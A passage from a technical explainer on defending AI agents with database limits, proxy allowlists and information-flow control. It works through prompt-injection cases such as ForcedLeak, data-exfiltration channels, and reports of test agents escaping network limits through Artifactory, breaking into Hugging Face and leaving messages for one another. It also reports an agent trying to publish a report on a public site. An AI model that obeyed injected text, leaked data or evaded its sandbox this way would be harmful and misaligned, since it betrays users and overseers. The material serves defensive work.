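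noise = (the most one person can change the total) ÷ ε

If the company counts no salary above £100,000 and sets ε to 1, each total will be wrong by £100,000 on average. Subtracting the two finance totals then gives Dana's salary with an average error of £150,000, which makes the estimate useless to an attacker. But the finance total is also off by about 16%. For a company of 5,000 people with a payroll of £255 million, the same noise is only 0.04% of the total. Noise therefore works much better for questions about large groups than for questions about small ones.

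Repeating a question can undo this protection. If the database adds fresh noise each time, averaging 100 answers cuts the typical error to a tenth. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) describes a partial remedy, returning the same noise whenever the same query or group of people comes up. An attacker can also combine answers to many different questions. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) used many noisy counts to reconstruct records protected by Diffix, a commercial privacy system.

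Differential privacy limits repeated questions with a privacy budget. Each answer uses up some ε, and the database stops answering when the total reaches a fixed limit. If the ε values are simply added together and the limit is 1, the company could allow 100 questions at ε = 0.01 each, which an agent exploring a dataset could use up in an afternoon. Each payroll total would also be off by £10 million on average, or about 4% even for the company of 5,000.

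Recent software makes better use of the privacy budget. *DPSQL+* (Matsumoto, Takakura and colleagues, 2026) combines noise with a minimum group size and tracks the privacy lost over many queries. In tests, it allowed substantially more queries than earlier software did with the same budget, but it accepts only a limited part of SQL. *PIMENTO* (2026) is designed for questions in ordinary language. A question can often be turned into several correct SQL queries, and the system tries to choose one that needs less noise. If that choice depends on the private data, it must also protect privacy.

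Such systems also differ in which questions they can answer. *Experiments & Analysis of Privacy-Preserving SQL Query Sanitization Systems* (2025) reports that PrivateSQL handles only counts, though it can answer an unlimited number of them from a noisy summary it prepares in advance. A newer system, DOP-SQL, handles a much wider range of totals and groupings.

| Protection | Does it hide Dana's salary? | What the agent can no longer answer |
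|---|---|---|
| Row limit | No | Questions that need a complete list |
| View without salaries | Yes | Any question about salaries |
| Minimum group size | No, unless the operator also checks earlier queries | Questions about small groups |
| Noise with a budget | Yes, to the degree that ε sets | Exact questions, most questions about small groups, and everything once the budget runs out |

A support agent that looks up a customer's order needs more than these protections to do so safely. The operator can use row-level security to show the agent only the records of the customer it is serving. The program that checks the customer's login should set the customer's identity, because a model that sets it could be manipulated into selecting another customer.

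### Old data and blocked tasks

An agent that queries a separate copy of the database may give outdated answers. A copy made every night is up to a day old, so the agent may tell a customer that an order hasn't shipped when it left that morning. The harm is probably greater than the share of changed records suggests, because customers tend to ask about orders that have just changed.

A PostgreSQL standby is usually much fresher, but it can cancel long queries. If the main server removes data that a query on the standby is still using, the standby must either delay the update or cancel the query. The operator sets the maximum delay. A longer delay lets more long queries finish but can leave the standby's data more out of date. An agent can retry a cancelled query, and it may well succeed the second time.

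Read-only mode also stops an agent from completing tasks that require making a change. Supabase's version blocks writes through queries and disables 11 tools, including those for changing the database's structure, deploying code and pausing a project. An operator can estimate how many tasks this affects from the same 200 user questions used to measure the loss from working offline. If 60 of them end in a change, such as a refund or a new address, a read-only agent can finish at most 140. For many of the 60, it can still find the record and decide what needs to change, which is most of the work.

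### Drafting changes for someone else to apply

The agent can hand over that last step by drafting the change for a person or another program to apply. For everyday changes to records, this could work as follows:

1. The agent looks up the record through its read-only account.
2. It fills in a fixed form with the record, the field, the old value, the new value and the reason.
3. A separate program checks the form against written rules, such as a list of fields that may change and a maximum refund.
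4. A person decides any case that the rules don't settle.
5. The program makes the change through its own account, which can update only the permitted fields, and logs it.

Having the agent fill in a form is safer than letting it draft SQL. A reviewer can understand "refund £40 on order 1182" in seconds, but an SQL command with one missing condition might refund every order in the table. The program should also reject the draft if the old value in the form no longer matches the database, because either someone has changed the record since the agent read it or the agent was reading an outdated copy.

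Supabase lets developers do something similar with changes to a database's structure. They can create a branch, which is a separate development copy, test a change there and then merge it into the real database. The merge carries over changes to structure and code but not to data, such as a corrected customer address. Outside read-only mode, an agent with the branching tools can also merge its own work without anyone reviewing it. An operator who wants a review should leave merging to a person.

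If the agent proposes 60 changes a day and a person takes a minute to review each one, review takes an hour a day. Rules that decide 45 of them automatically would cut that to 15 minutes. But an attacker who misleads the agent can still get changes that the rules allow, so a £50 limit on each refund should come with a limit on the day's total.

Human reviewers can also become careless. Supabase recommends that users approve each of the agent's calls, but warns that they will tire of it and that part of a request may be off the screen. In the attack on its connector, the agent could have drafted a reply to the ticket that contained the access tokens, and an employee who approved it after reading only the first line would have sent the tokens to the attacker. The review screen should therefore show the whole text, and the checking program should reject any reply that contains a stored token.

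## Allowing only listed sites and services

Some tasks need a live service that belongs to someone else. For example, a programming agent has to download software packages, and a travel assistant has to check whether a flight still has seats. The operator can't set the permissions on another company's database, and a stored copy would soon be out of date, but the operator can put the services the agent needs on an allowlist. The approved pages in Codex's indexed mode are one such list, although OpenAI maintains it rather than the operator.

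### How a proxy enforces the list

A proxy is a program that stands between the agent and the network and passes on only the requests that its rules permit. Anthropic describes a typical arrangement in the documentation for Claude Code. The user turns on a sandbox, a restricted environment that the computer's operating system enforces around the commands the agent runs. A command that needs a website then goes through these steps:

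1. The operating system gives the command no route to the internet except through the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox.
2. The proxy compares the name of the requested site with the user's lists of allowed and denied sites.
3. If the site is on neither list, Claude Code normally asks the user. In strict mode, the proxy refuses the connection.
4. If the list allows the site, the proxy looks up its numerical address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only back to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses.
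5. Otherwise, the proxy passes the connection on.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why the operating system should enforce the limits. The agent's own software can inspect a command before it starts, but not the other programs that the command launches. The operating system's limits apply to the command and every program it launches.

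Claude Code's sandbox covers only commands. The agent's page-fetching tool and its connectors to other services run outside it, so the page-fetching tool may still open a site that isn't on the sandbox's list. An operator who wants one list to cover everything has to run the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine.

Encryption also limits what a proxy can check. Most web traffic is encrypted, and Claude Code's proxy doesn't normally decrypt it, so the proxy can check only the site name that the command gives it. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could give a misleading name and reach a site that isn't on the list. To check more than the name, a proxy has to decrypt each request, inspect it and encrypt it again. The operator must then protect the proxy carefully, because it can read every password and document that passes through.

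### Four levels of detail

A rule can allow a whole domain, certain paths within it, certain methods or only fixed operations. Suppose a company keeps the code for its online shop on GitHub and wants an agent to fix the bugs that people report there. The table shows what happens as the company narrows its rule. Each row keeps the restrictions above it unless the text says otherwise.

| Level | What the rule allows | Danger it removes | Legitimate use it blocks |
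|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Any request to GitHub | Sending data to a server that the attacker owns | Reading a manual on another site |
| Path | Only addresses within the shop's own project | Reading hostile text in strangers' projects, or posting data there | Reading the code of an outside library that the shop uses |
| Method | Only requests that ask for a page | Posting comments, and changing or deleting code | Submitting the finished fix |
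| Fixed operation | "Read fault report number N" and "submit a fix to the agent's own branch" | Hiding data in a free-form web address | Anything the company didn't foresee, such as searching the reports for a phrase |

Every web request has a method. GET retrieves a page, while others, such as POST and DELETE, usually submit or remove something. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) includes a short program that blocks every request that doesn't use GET and logs the ones it blocks. A GET request can still carry data in its address or trigger a change on a badly designed site. The rule also blocks some harmless requests that use POST, including Git's usual way of downloading code over the web.

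With a fixed operation, the agent names the operation and fills in arguments of set types, such as a whole number from 1 to 9,999, a date or a choice from a list. The proxy rejects anything else and builds the request itself. The company can then restore a useful ability that the method rule took away, because the proxy can accept a fix for one branch (a separate line of work on the code) and refuse changes anywhere else. Anthropic's web version of Claude Code similarly checks that the agent sends code only to the branch set for the task. In another of Cloudflare's examples, the proxy adds the sandbox's identifier to each file request, so the agent can reach only its own files.

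Typed arguments can't do much about a field that has to hold free text, such as the code for a bug fix. An agent under an attacker's control could put stolen data in that code. Only colleagues would see the data if the shop's project is private, but anyone could see it if the project is public.

The operator can also change the rules during a task. Cloudflare suggests letting an agent download its packages at the start and then blocking its access to the package sites. The agent does most of its work without that access, but it can't download another package if it needs one later.

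### Keeping credentials in the proxy

Many services require a key or password. If the agent can read the key, an injected instruction can cause it to send the key to an attacker. A safer design keeps the key in the proxy, which adds it to each request after the request leaves the sandbox.

Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of the real key. The proxy swaps in the real key when the request goes to a site the user has named for that key. If the user names no site, the proxy swaps in the key on requests to every allowed site, so an agent could send a GitHub key to an unrelated service. The proxy must decrypt traffic to make the swap. If the user hasn't set up decryption, the service receives only the placeholder, so the login fails but the key isn't exposed.

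This design protects the key but does not limit what the agent can do with it. If the key permits deleting projects, the agent can still send a delete request through the proxy, which will add the key unless another rule blocks the request. The operator should therefore choose a key with as few rights as possible, as with a database account.

### A listed site can change hands

Even a narrow, well-enforced rule will fail if the operator is wrong about the site. Operators often assume, for example, that a site still belongs to whoever owned it when they added it to the list.

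In 2025, Noma Security demonstrated ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, an outsider could plant instructions in a sales enquiry. When an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent would collect customer records and send them to an outside server. Salesforce kept a list of trusted domains but had let the registration of one lapse, so anyone could have registered that domain and received the records there.

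Salesforce regained the domain. The company learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and introduced a stricter control on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this control stops agents from sending output to any address outside a list of trusted ones. The fix is sensible, but it is also an allowlist, so it could fail in the same way if another listed domain expires.

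Split-view poisoning relies on lapsed domains in the same way. Each allowlist entry should include an owner's name and the domain's expiry date. An organisation should remove its own domains from every list before giving them up.

### A listed site can hold data for strangers

Many sites store files or messages for anyone who opens an account. If a rule allows the whole site, the agent can send data to any account on it, including an attacker's. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak.

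Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss inside the company that involved no attacker. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier, a separate model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. A domain rule that already allowed the site for downloading code would not have stopped the upload.

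Ready-made lists can allow many such sites at once. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* offers a list of about 170 domains that programmers often need, including GitHub and the storage services of Amazon and Google, where anyone can rent space. GitLab leaves this list off by default and warns that it could let data leak. PromptArmor, which demonstrated the attack on Google's Antigravity, advises Salesforce customers to avoid wildcard entries that would cover sites hosting other people's content.

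The operator can narrow an allowlist entry to one project's path or block requests that write data. A read-only rule interferes little with the agent's work if the agent uses the site only for downloads.

### A listed service can reach further than the agent

An agent with no internet access may still be able to reach the internet through a connected service it can use. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. The agents had no internet access of their own but could use Artifactory, a package service that connected to the internet to download software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to make it send other requests for them, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

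Rebuilding Artifactory didn't stop agents from using it to reach the internet. They had first done so in May. After heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and tightened its access controls. By 8 July, the day OpenAI gives for the end of the rebuild, agents had found another way to get internet access through it. Artifactory also stored agents' files where other agents could read them, and agents that were supposed to work alone had used it as a message board by leaving files for one another.

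InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports GitLab's conclusion, from its analysis of the escape, that putting a service on an allowlist doesn't make it trustworthy. The agents were unusually dangerous because most of the activity came from an advanced research model, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, and the task was to exploit software. An ordinary support agent is much less likely to look for flaws in a package service. But an attacker who already knows of a flaw could describe it to the agent in an injected instruction, so the operator shouldn't rely on the agent's lack of interest or skill.

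The most reliable remedy is to disconnect the service from the internet. Staff can copy approved packages into it, which gives the agent a frozen collection of software and no indirect route to the internet. Projects then have to wait for any new package they need. If the wait is too long, the operator can let the service connect to a few package sites, but then has to ask the same questions about those sites.

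A program on the same computer can also have more access than the agent. InfoQ describes attacks in which an agent changed a file inside its sandbox, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on that file with more permissions than the agent had. NVIDIA therefore recommends that agents never be able to write to configuration files, even if a user approves.

### The restriction may be off

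An allowlist may go unenforced without the operator noticing. GitLab's agents run inside a sandbox only if the sandbox software is installed and has the permissions it needs. Otherwise, GitLab by default runs the task without the sandbox and logs a warning. The agent can then contact any site the machine can reach, even if it isn't on the list.

A system fails open if it keeps running without its protection when something breaks, and fails closed if it stops. Claude Code also fails open by default. Its sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may also retry it outside the sandbox, and some permission settings let it do this without asking. Users can turn off both the fallback and the retry.

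Developers may let a system fail open so that a fault in the sandbox doesn't stop all work. In June 2026, GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) recorded such a fault. After a change to the default setup, many agents could not start because the sandbox's proxy didn't support a type of connection they needed. But if an agent can read private data or change something important, losing the use of it for a few hours will usually do less harm than letting it run unrestricted for that long.

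GitLab now lets administrators require the sandbox, so that a task fails if the sandbox is missing. But GitLab checks only for a program with the right name, and a project that supplies its own software can control what that program does. A firewall outside the agent's environment protects better because it works whether or not the sandbox starts.

Operators can test the restriction by having the agent request a harmless site that isn't on the list and checking that the request fails. Commands that a user types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox, so a request typed by hand may not test the agent's restrictions.

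### How much can leak through fixed choices

Even if every assumption holds, an agent can pass information to the owner of a listed site through its choice of requests. Ayush Paul's alphabetical directory did this one letter at a time. The amount depends on how many choices the agent has. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a choice among N options can carry at most log₂ N bits. The limit for a series of requests is

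maximum leak = number of requests × log₂(number of options per request)

Suppose an agent may request any of 1,024 fixed pages. An observer who sees which page it requests learns at most 10 bits each time, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. If the address instead includes a free-form field of 100 base64 characters, one request can carry 600 bits, because each character has 64 (2⁶) possible values and so carries 6 bits. The table shows how many requests an agent would need to send 600 bits in other ways.

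| What the agent chooses in each request | Maximum bits per request | Requests needed for 600 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of 26 links, as in Paul's directory | 4.7 | 128 |
| One of 1,024 fixed pages | 10 | 60 |
| A fault report numbered from 1 to 9,999 | 13.3 | 46 |
| 100 free base64 characters | 600 | 1 |

The fault-report operation has a typed argument, but it leaks slightly more per request than the fixed pages because it offers more choices. A builder should therefore allow only the argument values the task needs. If the company has 300 open reports, accepting only their numbers cuts the limit to 8.2 bits per request.

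Limiting the number of requests also helps. If an agent can choose among 1,024 pages, each request can convey 10 bits. A secret key of 40 random base64 characters contains 240 bits, so the agent would need at least 24 requests to send it. At ten requests an hour, that would take more than two hours, which might be long enough for someone to notice. But a short secret needs few requests. The agent could send a 12-letter name in six, because 1,024 pages are enough to give every pair of letters its own page.

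These figures count only the choice of page, but the timing of a request can also carry information. An observer who can tell whether a request arrived in an odd or an even second gets another bit.

Fixed choices therefore slow a leak but don't stop it. To stop it, the operator has to make the requests independent of the agent. For example, the proxy could download all 1,024 pages every night and answer the agent from its own copies. The site's owner would see the same requests every night and learn nothing about the agent's work. But this doesn't work when the agent needs live access to a service.

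### Blocked tasks and upkeep

An allowlist blocks some useful work even when the right site is on it. Most database programs connect directly instead of through Claude Code's proxy, so they fail inside the sandbox. Docker, a tool for running software in containers, doesn't work there either. Anthropic's documentation explains how to run such tools outside the sandbox, but they then have the user's full access. An agent that can edit a script they run may gain that access too.

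Blocked connections can also waste time. GitLab's *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode* describes agents that kept trying to reach connectors the sandbox had blocked. An agent should get a clear refusal that names the blocked site, so it can try something else or report the problem.

Someone has to keep the list up to date. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that when Salesforce introduced its stricter control, administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. Anthropic, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new ability needs its own settings. Old entries also need review. GitLab allows up to 500 domains on a list, and checking them all at five minutes each would take about 42 hours.

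A log of refused connections makes it easier to find sites missing from the allowlist. NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox records the destination of each blocked connection, the program that attempted it and the reason for the refusal. An operator can start with a very short list and add sites when legitimate work fails because they are blocked. But an attacker's failed attempts appear in the same log, so somebody has to find out why the agent tried to reach each site before adding it.

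### Approval prompts and habit

A system can ask the user whether to allow an unlisted site instead of refusing it. This lets work continue and spares the operator from foreseeing every need, but it depends on the user reading the question.

A sandbox reduces permission prompts because the agent doesn't have to ask before acting within its limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in the company's own use. That figure covers limits on both files and websites, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the change.

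The remaining prompts may not provide much protection. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But the company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers each saw one prompt during a coding session that showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

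Anthropic used these results to support replacing most prompts with its classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own computers. Even so, real users could do several times better than the testers and still miss many dangerous commands. The decline over a session suggests that cutting prompts by 84% would help, but even the early rate of 17% is far too low for prompts to be the main protection.

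Companies have responded in opposite ways. Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* in August 2025 that its agents would ask people to confirm more actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. A year later, Anthropic made its classifier the default for many Claude Code users. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did, but missed 116.

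Prompts can also weaken the list permanently. If a Claude Code user chooses not to be asked again about a site, the site stays open in later sessions. NVIDIA considers one approval inadequate for later uses and wants a new one each time an agent needs to exceed its limits. This makes each exception narrower but produces more prompts, and NVIDIA warns that users get into the habit of approving them.

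For an agent with private data, it is usually better to refuse unlisted sites during the task and have someone review the refusals afterwards. The reviewer isn't waiting for the agent to finish, so they can take a few minutes to find out who runs the site. A classifier can then act as a second check on requests to listed sites.

### A review checklist

The operator should answer these questions before adding an entry, and again at least once a year. They should run the tests on a machine without private data, using an account that can't affect real users.

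| What to review | Questions | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who controls the site? Can strangers open accounts or store files there? | Record the owner's name. If strangers can store files, allow only certain paths or operations. |
| Reach | What can the service contact that the agent can't? Does any program outside the sandbox act on files the agent can change? | Remove connections that the service doesn't need, and block the agent from writing to those files. |
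| Write operations | What can the agent publish, change or delete with the key that the proxy holds? | Replace the key if it has more rights than the task needs. Then try each forbidden kind of write and confirm that it fails. |
| Expiry | When does the domain registration end? When does the key expire? When will the agent no longer need the site? | Remove the entry on the earliest of these dates unless somebody renews it. |
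| Failure | What happens if the sandbox or the proxy doesn't start, or stops during a task? | Stop each one in turn and have the agent request both a listed and an unlisted site. Both requests should fail. |

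## Trust when tools are combined and steps are repeated

An agent can be unsafe even if an operator has reviewed each of its tools and found them all acceptable. Suppose a company gives an agent a read-only database of orders and supplier contracts, which only staff can write to, and an allowlisted messaging service for talking to customers. Each tool passes review because the database can't send anything out and the messaging service holds no contracts. But an agent with both can read a contract and send it to a customer, and a customer can instruct it to do so in a message. This attack requires both tools, whereas in the Supabase case a single connector was enough.

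Reviewing every combination of tools quickly becomes impractical as the number of tools grows. Ten tools make 45 pairs, 20 make 190, and some leaks need three tools. Banning this pair would also stop the agent from telling customers that their orders have shipped, which is probably the reason the company wanted both tools. Whether a message is safe depends on what the agent read before writing it and on who will receive it.

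The problem predates AI agents. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Dorothy Denning (1976) observed that most access controls govern each access separately and ignore the paths that a set of permissions opens for data. She proposed labeling the data and controlling where it flows.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, set out rules in 1973 for keeping information secret. Under these rules, every file has a secrecy level, such as secret or top secret, and every running program has a clearance. A program may read only files at or below its clearance and write only to files at or above it. A program cleared for top secret files therefore can't copy one into an unclassified file.

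In 1977, Kenneth Biba reversed these rules to protect integrity, that is, to keep unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. Under his rules, a program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to data no more trustworthy than itself.

Denning's model also covers labels that can't all be ranked from lowest to highest. In her example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. Neither medical nor financial data ranks above the other, but a document that combines them may go only to places cleared for both. She arranged the labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have exactly one least restrictive label that covers both. She also showed that a sequence of steps obeys the rules if each step does, so a program can check the steps one at a time.

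Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to AI agents. Each piece of data carries a label for trust and a label for secrecy, and anything the agent derives from several pieces follows a combination rule:

- trust of the result = the lowest trust of any input;
- secrecy of the result = the highest secrecy of any input.

The secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

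A language model produces each word from all the text in its context, and nobody can reliably tell which parts shaped the result. The rule therefore normally gives the output the combined label of the whole context.

### One run of five calls

Maya, an employee of the company above, asks the agent to find out why order 1182 is late and send the customer, Lee, an update. Lee's latest message contains a hidden instruction to look up what the company pays its supplier and include the figure in the reply. The context starts out trusted, and anyone may read it.

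| Call | Label on what comes back | Label on the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read order 1182 in the database | Trusted; staff and Lee may read | Trusted; staff and Lee |
| 2. Read Lee's latest message | Untrusted; staff and Lee may read | Untrusted; staff and Lee |
| 3. Read the supplier's contract in the database | Trusted; only staff may read | Untrusted; only staff |
| 4. Search a frozen snapshot for delays at the port | Untrusted; anyone may read | Untrusted; only staff |
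| 5. Send Lee a message | Refused | Untrusted; only staff |

Before each call, a program compares the labels with a policy for that tool. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a tool to send data out if the agent chose the call in a trusted context or if every recipient may read the data. Call 5 meets neither condition, because the context has been untrusted since call 2, and since call 3 it has included material that Lee may not read.

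If the agent had ignored the hidden instruction and skipped call 3, the program would have allowed the message, because Lee has permission to read everything else. The program doesn't have to detect the injection, so an attacker can't bypass it by wording the injection cleverly.

The same check would block some legitimate replies. If Maya had asked the agent to read the contract's delivery terms, its reply to Lee would carry the contract's label, and the program would block it even if it gave only the new delivery date.

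The labels also have to be right. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. If the company marked the contract as readable by customers, the program would let the price through.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built these checks into an agent called FIDES. Its main addition lets the agent use untrusted text without showing it to the planner, the model that decides which tools to call. When a tool's result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result under a name and shows the planner only the name. The planner can then pass that name to another tool without seeing the result.

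If the task requires reading the text, the planner can send a question about it to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern. For example, the quarantined model can summarise three emails, and the planner can send the summary to a colleague without reading the emails or the summary. The planner can also read the stored text directly, but its context then takes on the text's label.

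The team tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with planted injections. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

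The checks cut the basic agent's average completion rate across the four settings from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate was about 16 percentage points higher than that of the basic agent with checks.

In the attack tests, the team counted 152 successful injections against the basic agent without checks and 21 against FIDES without checks. With checks, it counted none against either agent. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding text recovers some of the lost tasks. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks, but the team inspected them and judged that none was a real breach.

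The zero depends on how the team labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. An operator can't consult a list of future attacks, so a real deployment will probably have some wrong labels.

The guarantee also covers only explicit flows, in which the agent copies or derives data from a source. In an implicit flow, somebody learns a fact from what the agent does. Denning's example is a program that sets b to zero only if a is zero, so that b reveals something about a although the program never copies it. Similarly, if an agent writes to a supplier only when the contract has a penalty clause, sending the message reveals that the clause exists, whatever the message says. Costa and colleagues chose not to block implicit flows because doing so would stop an agent that had read anything secret from using almost any tool with publicly visible effects.

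Untrusted text can also spoil an answer without breaking a rule. An email could contain an instruction that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent would then send.

### CaMeL and its cost

CaMeL, another design from 2025, also separates a planner from a quarantined model, but its planner must fix its plan earlier. It writes a short program for the whole task from the user's request, before seeing any outside data. An interpreter then runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension to CaMeL, explains that the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call.

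For Maya's request, the program might read the order and Lee's message, have the quarantined model draft a reply, and then send it. It has no step for reading the contract, and Lee's message can't add one. Outside data can determine which of the planner's prewritten branches runs, but it can't create a new one.

This is a strong guarantee, but it makes some ordinary tasks impossible. An agent can't carry out the items on a to-do list if it has to choose all its actions before reading the list. FIDES can read the list first, but its policy may then block the actions.

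Published accounts differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping "comparable task performance". Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this kind, including CaMeL and FIDES, reduce task completion by up to 30%.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how much CaMeL reduces task completion on newer models. They used 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others, and ran CaMeL on every agent. Task completion fell by 21.6 points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models therefore seem to lose less, but 13 points is still a large loss. Most failures occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing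 the data.

### Secure agents that are unsafe together

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that combining agents creates the same problem as combining tools. They gave one agent access to a database of job applicants, gave another access to email and Slack, and put a third in charge of both. All three ran CaMeL without additional data policies. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack, but the database contained a hidden instruction to also email the data to an outside address.

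The first two programs worked as planned. The database agent returned the records, and the agent in charge had them summarised without showing them to its planner. It then put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planner added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

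Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. Denning described a related fault in 1976, in which a system lost a label between the end of one program and the start of another.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request one agent sends another into instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output, and data, which the receiving planner can refer to by name but can't read. The table gives the share of the 949 attacks on each model that succeeded on an extended version of AgentDojo.

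| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL cost another 3.2 points on average beyond ordinary CaMeL, and less than one point for the two strongest models.

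The test shows no security benefit for GPT-5.5, because the model resisted every attack unaided. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on this resistance, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition had some success against every leading model tested. With such a model, an operator gives up some completed tasks for protection against attacks that AgentDojo doesn't contain. This trade-off is easier to justify for an agent that can make payments than for one that drafts meeting notes.

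The guarantee covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each takes instructions from just one other agent, and the current interpreter can miss some implicit flows.

### When labels only tighten

The combination rule can make a label more restrictive but never less, so restrictions build up over time, an effect researchers call label creep. Under a 1969 scheme called the high-water mark, a file took on the highest secrecy level of anything open at the time. If someone checked a spelling while writing a secret report, the dictionary file became secret too. Similarly, an agent that works for long enough may end up with its whole context labeled untrusted and closed to anyone outside the company.

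In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested how much a better arrangement of agents could help. They simulated tasks of 20 tool calls without a language model, and counted a call as exposed if it introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. When five agents shared the work and 4 of the 20 calls were sensitive, routing everything through a central agent exposed about 5 percentage points more calls than letting the agents communicate directly.

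Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped, as did using more agents. But if every agent can talk to every other, 5 agents have 10 connections to monitor and 20 agents have 190. Even the best arrangement left many calls under a sensitive label. The simulation doesn't show how many tasks would fail, because a policy might allow many of those calls anyway.

Hiding untrusted text from the planner, as FIDES and CaMeL do, slows label creep because it keeps that text out of the planner's context. It doesn't help when the planner has to read the text.

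The quarantined model can then give the planner an answer chosen from a fixed list. For example, it might have to classify Lee's message as a delivery question, a refund request or a complaint. FIDES can record that the answer is untrusted but is one of only three options, and a policy can let the agent act on it. A choice among three options carries at most 1.6 bits, too little to hold an injected instruction. Lee could still get the agent to choose the wrong option, so the operator should make sure that no wrong choice can do serious harm. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo test, so its practical value is still uncertain.

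Some tasks need an exception to the labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of exception. Declassification releases specified secret information, while endorsement lets the agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. Maya would need declassification to tell Lee the contract's delivery date.

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that can ask its user for an endorsement. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES. It also completed up to 9% more tasks when no human could step in.

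The team counted decisions in runs without attacks and assumed the user would approve each one. The result shows that endorsement saves time, but not that users would notice a malicious email. The risk that they would miss one is considerable, given how rarely the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command, and one careless endorsement could authorise all ten actions. Prudentia doesn't offer declassification, because Kolluri and colleagues think decisions to release private data depend too much on the situation.

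Other designs from 2026 put limits on automatic exceptions:

- FLOWSEAL, described in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), applies its labels first and calls a content checker only when it doesn't know whether to trust the recipient. The checker sees every record that may have fed into the message, which helps it catch paraphrased secrets.
- *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a language model point out evidence for a release but doesn't let the model's explanation authorise it.
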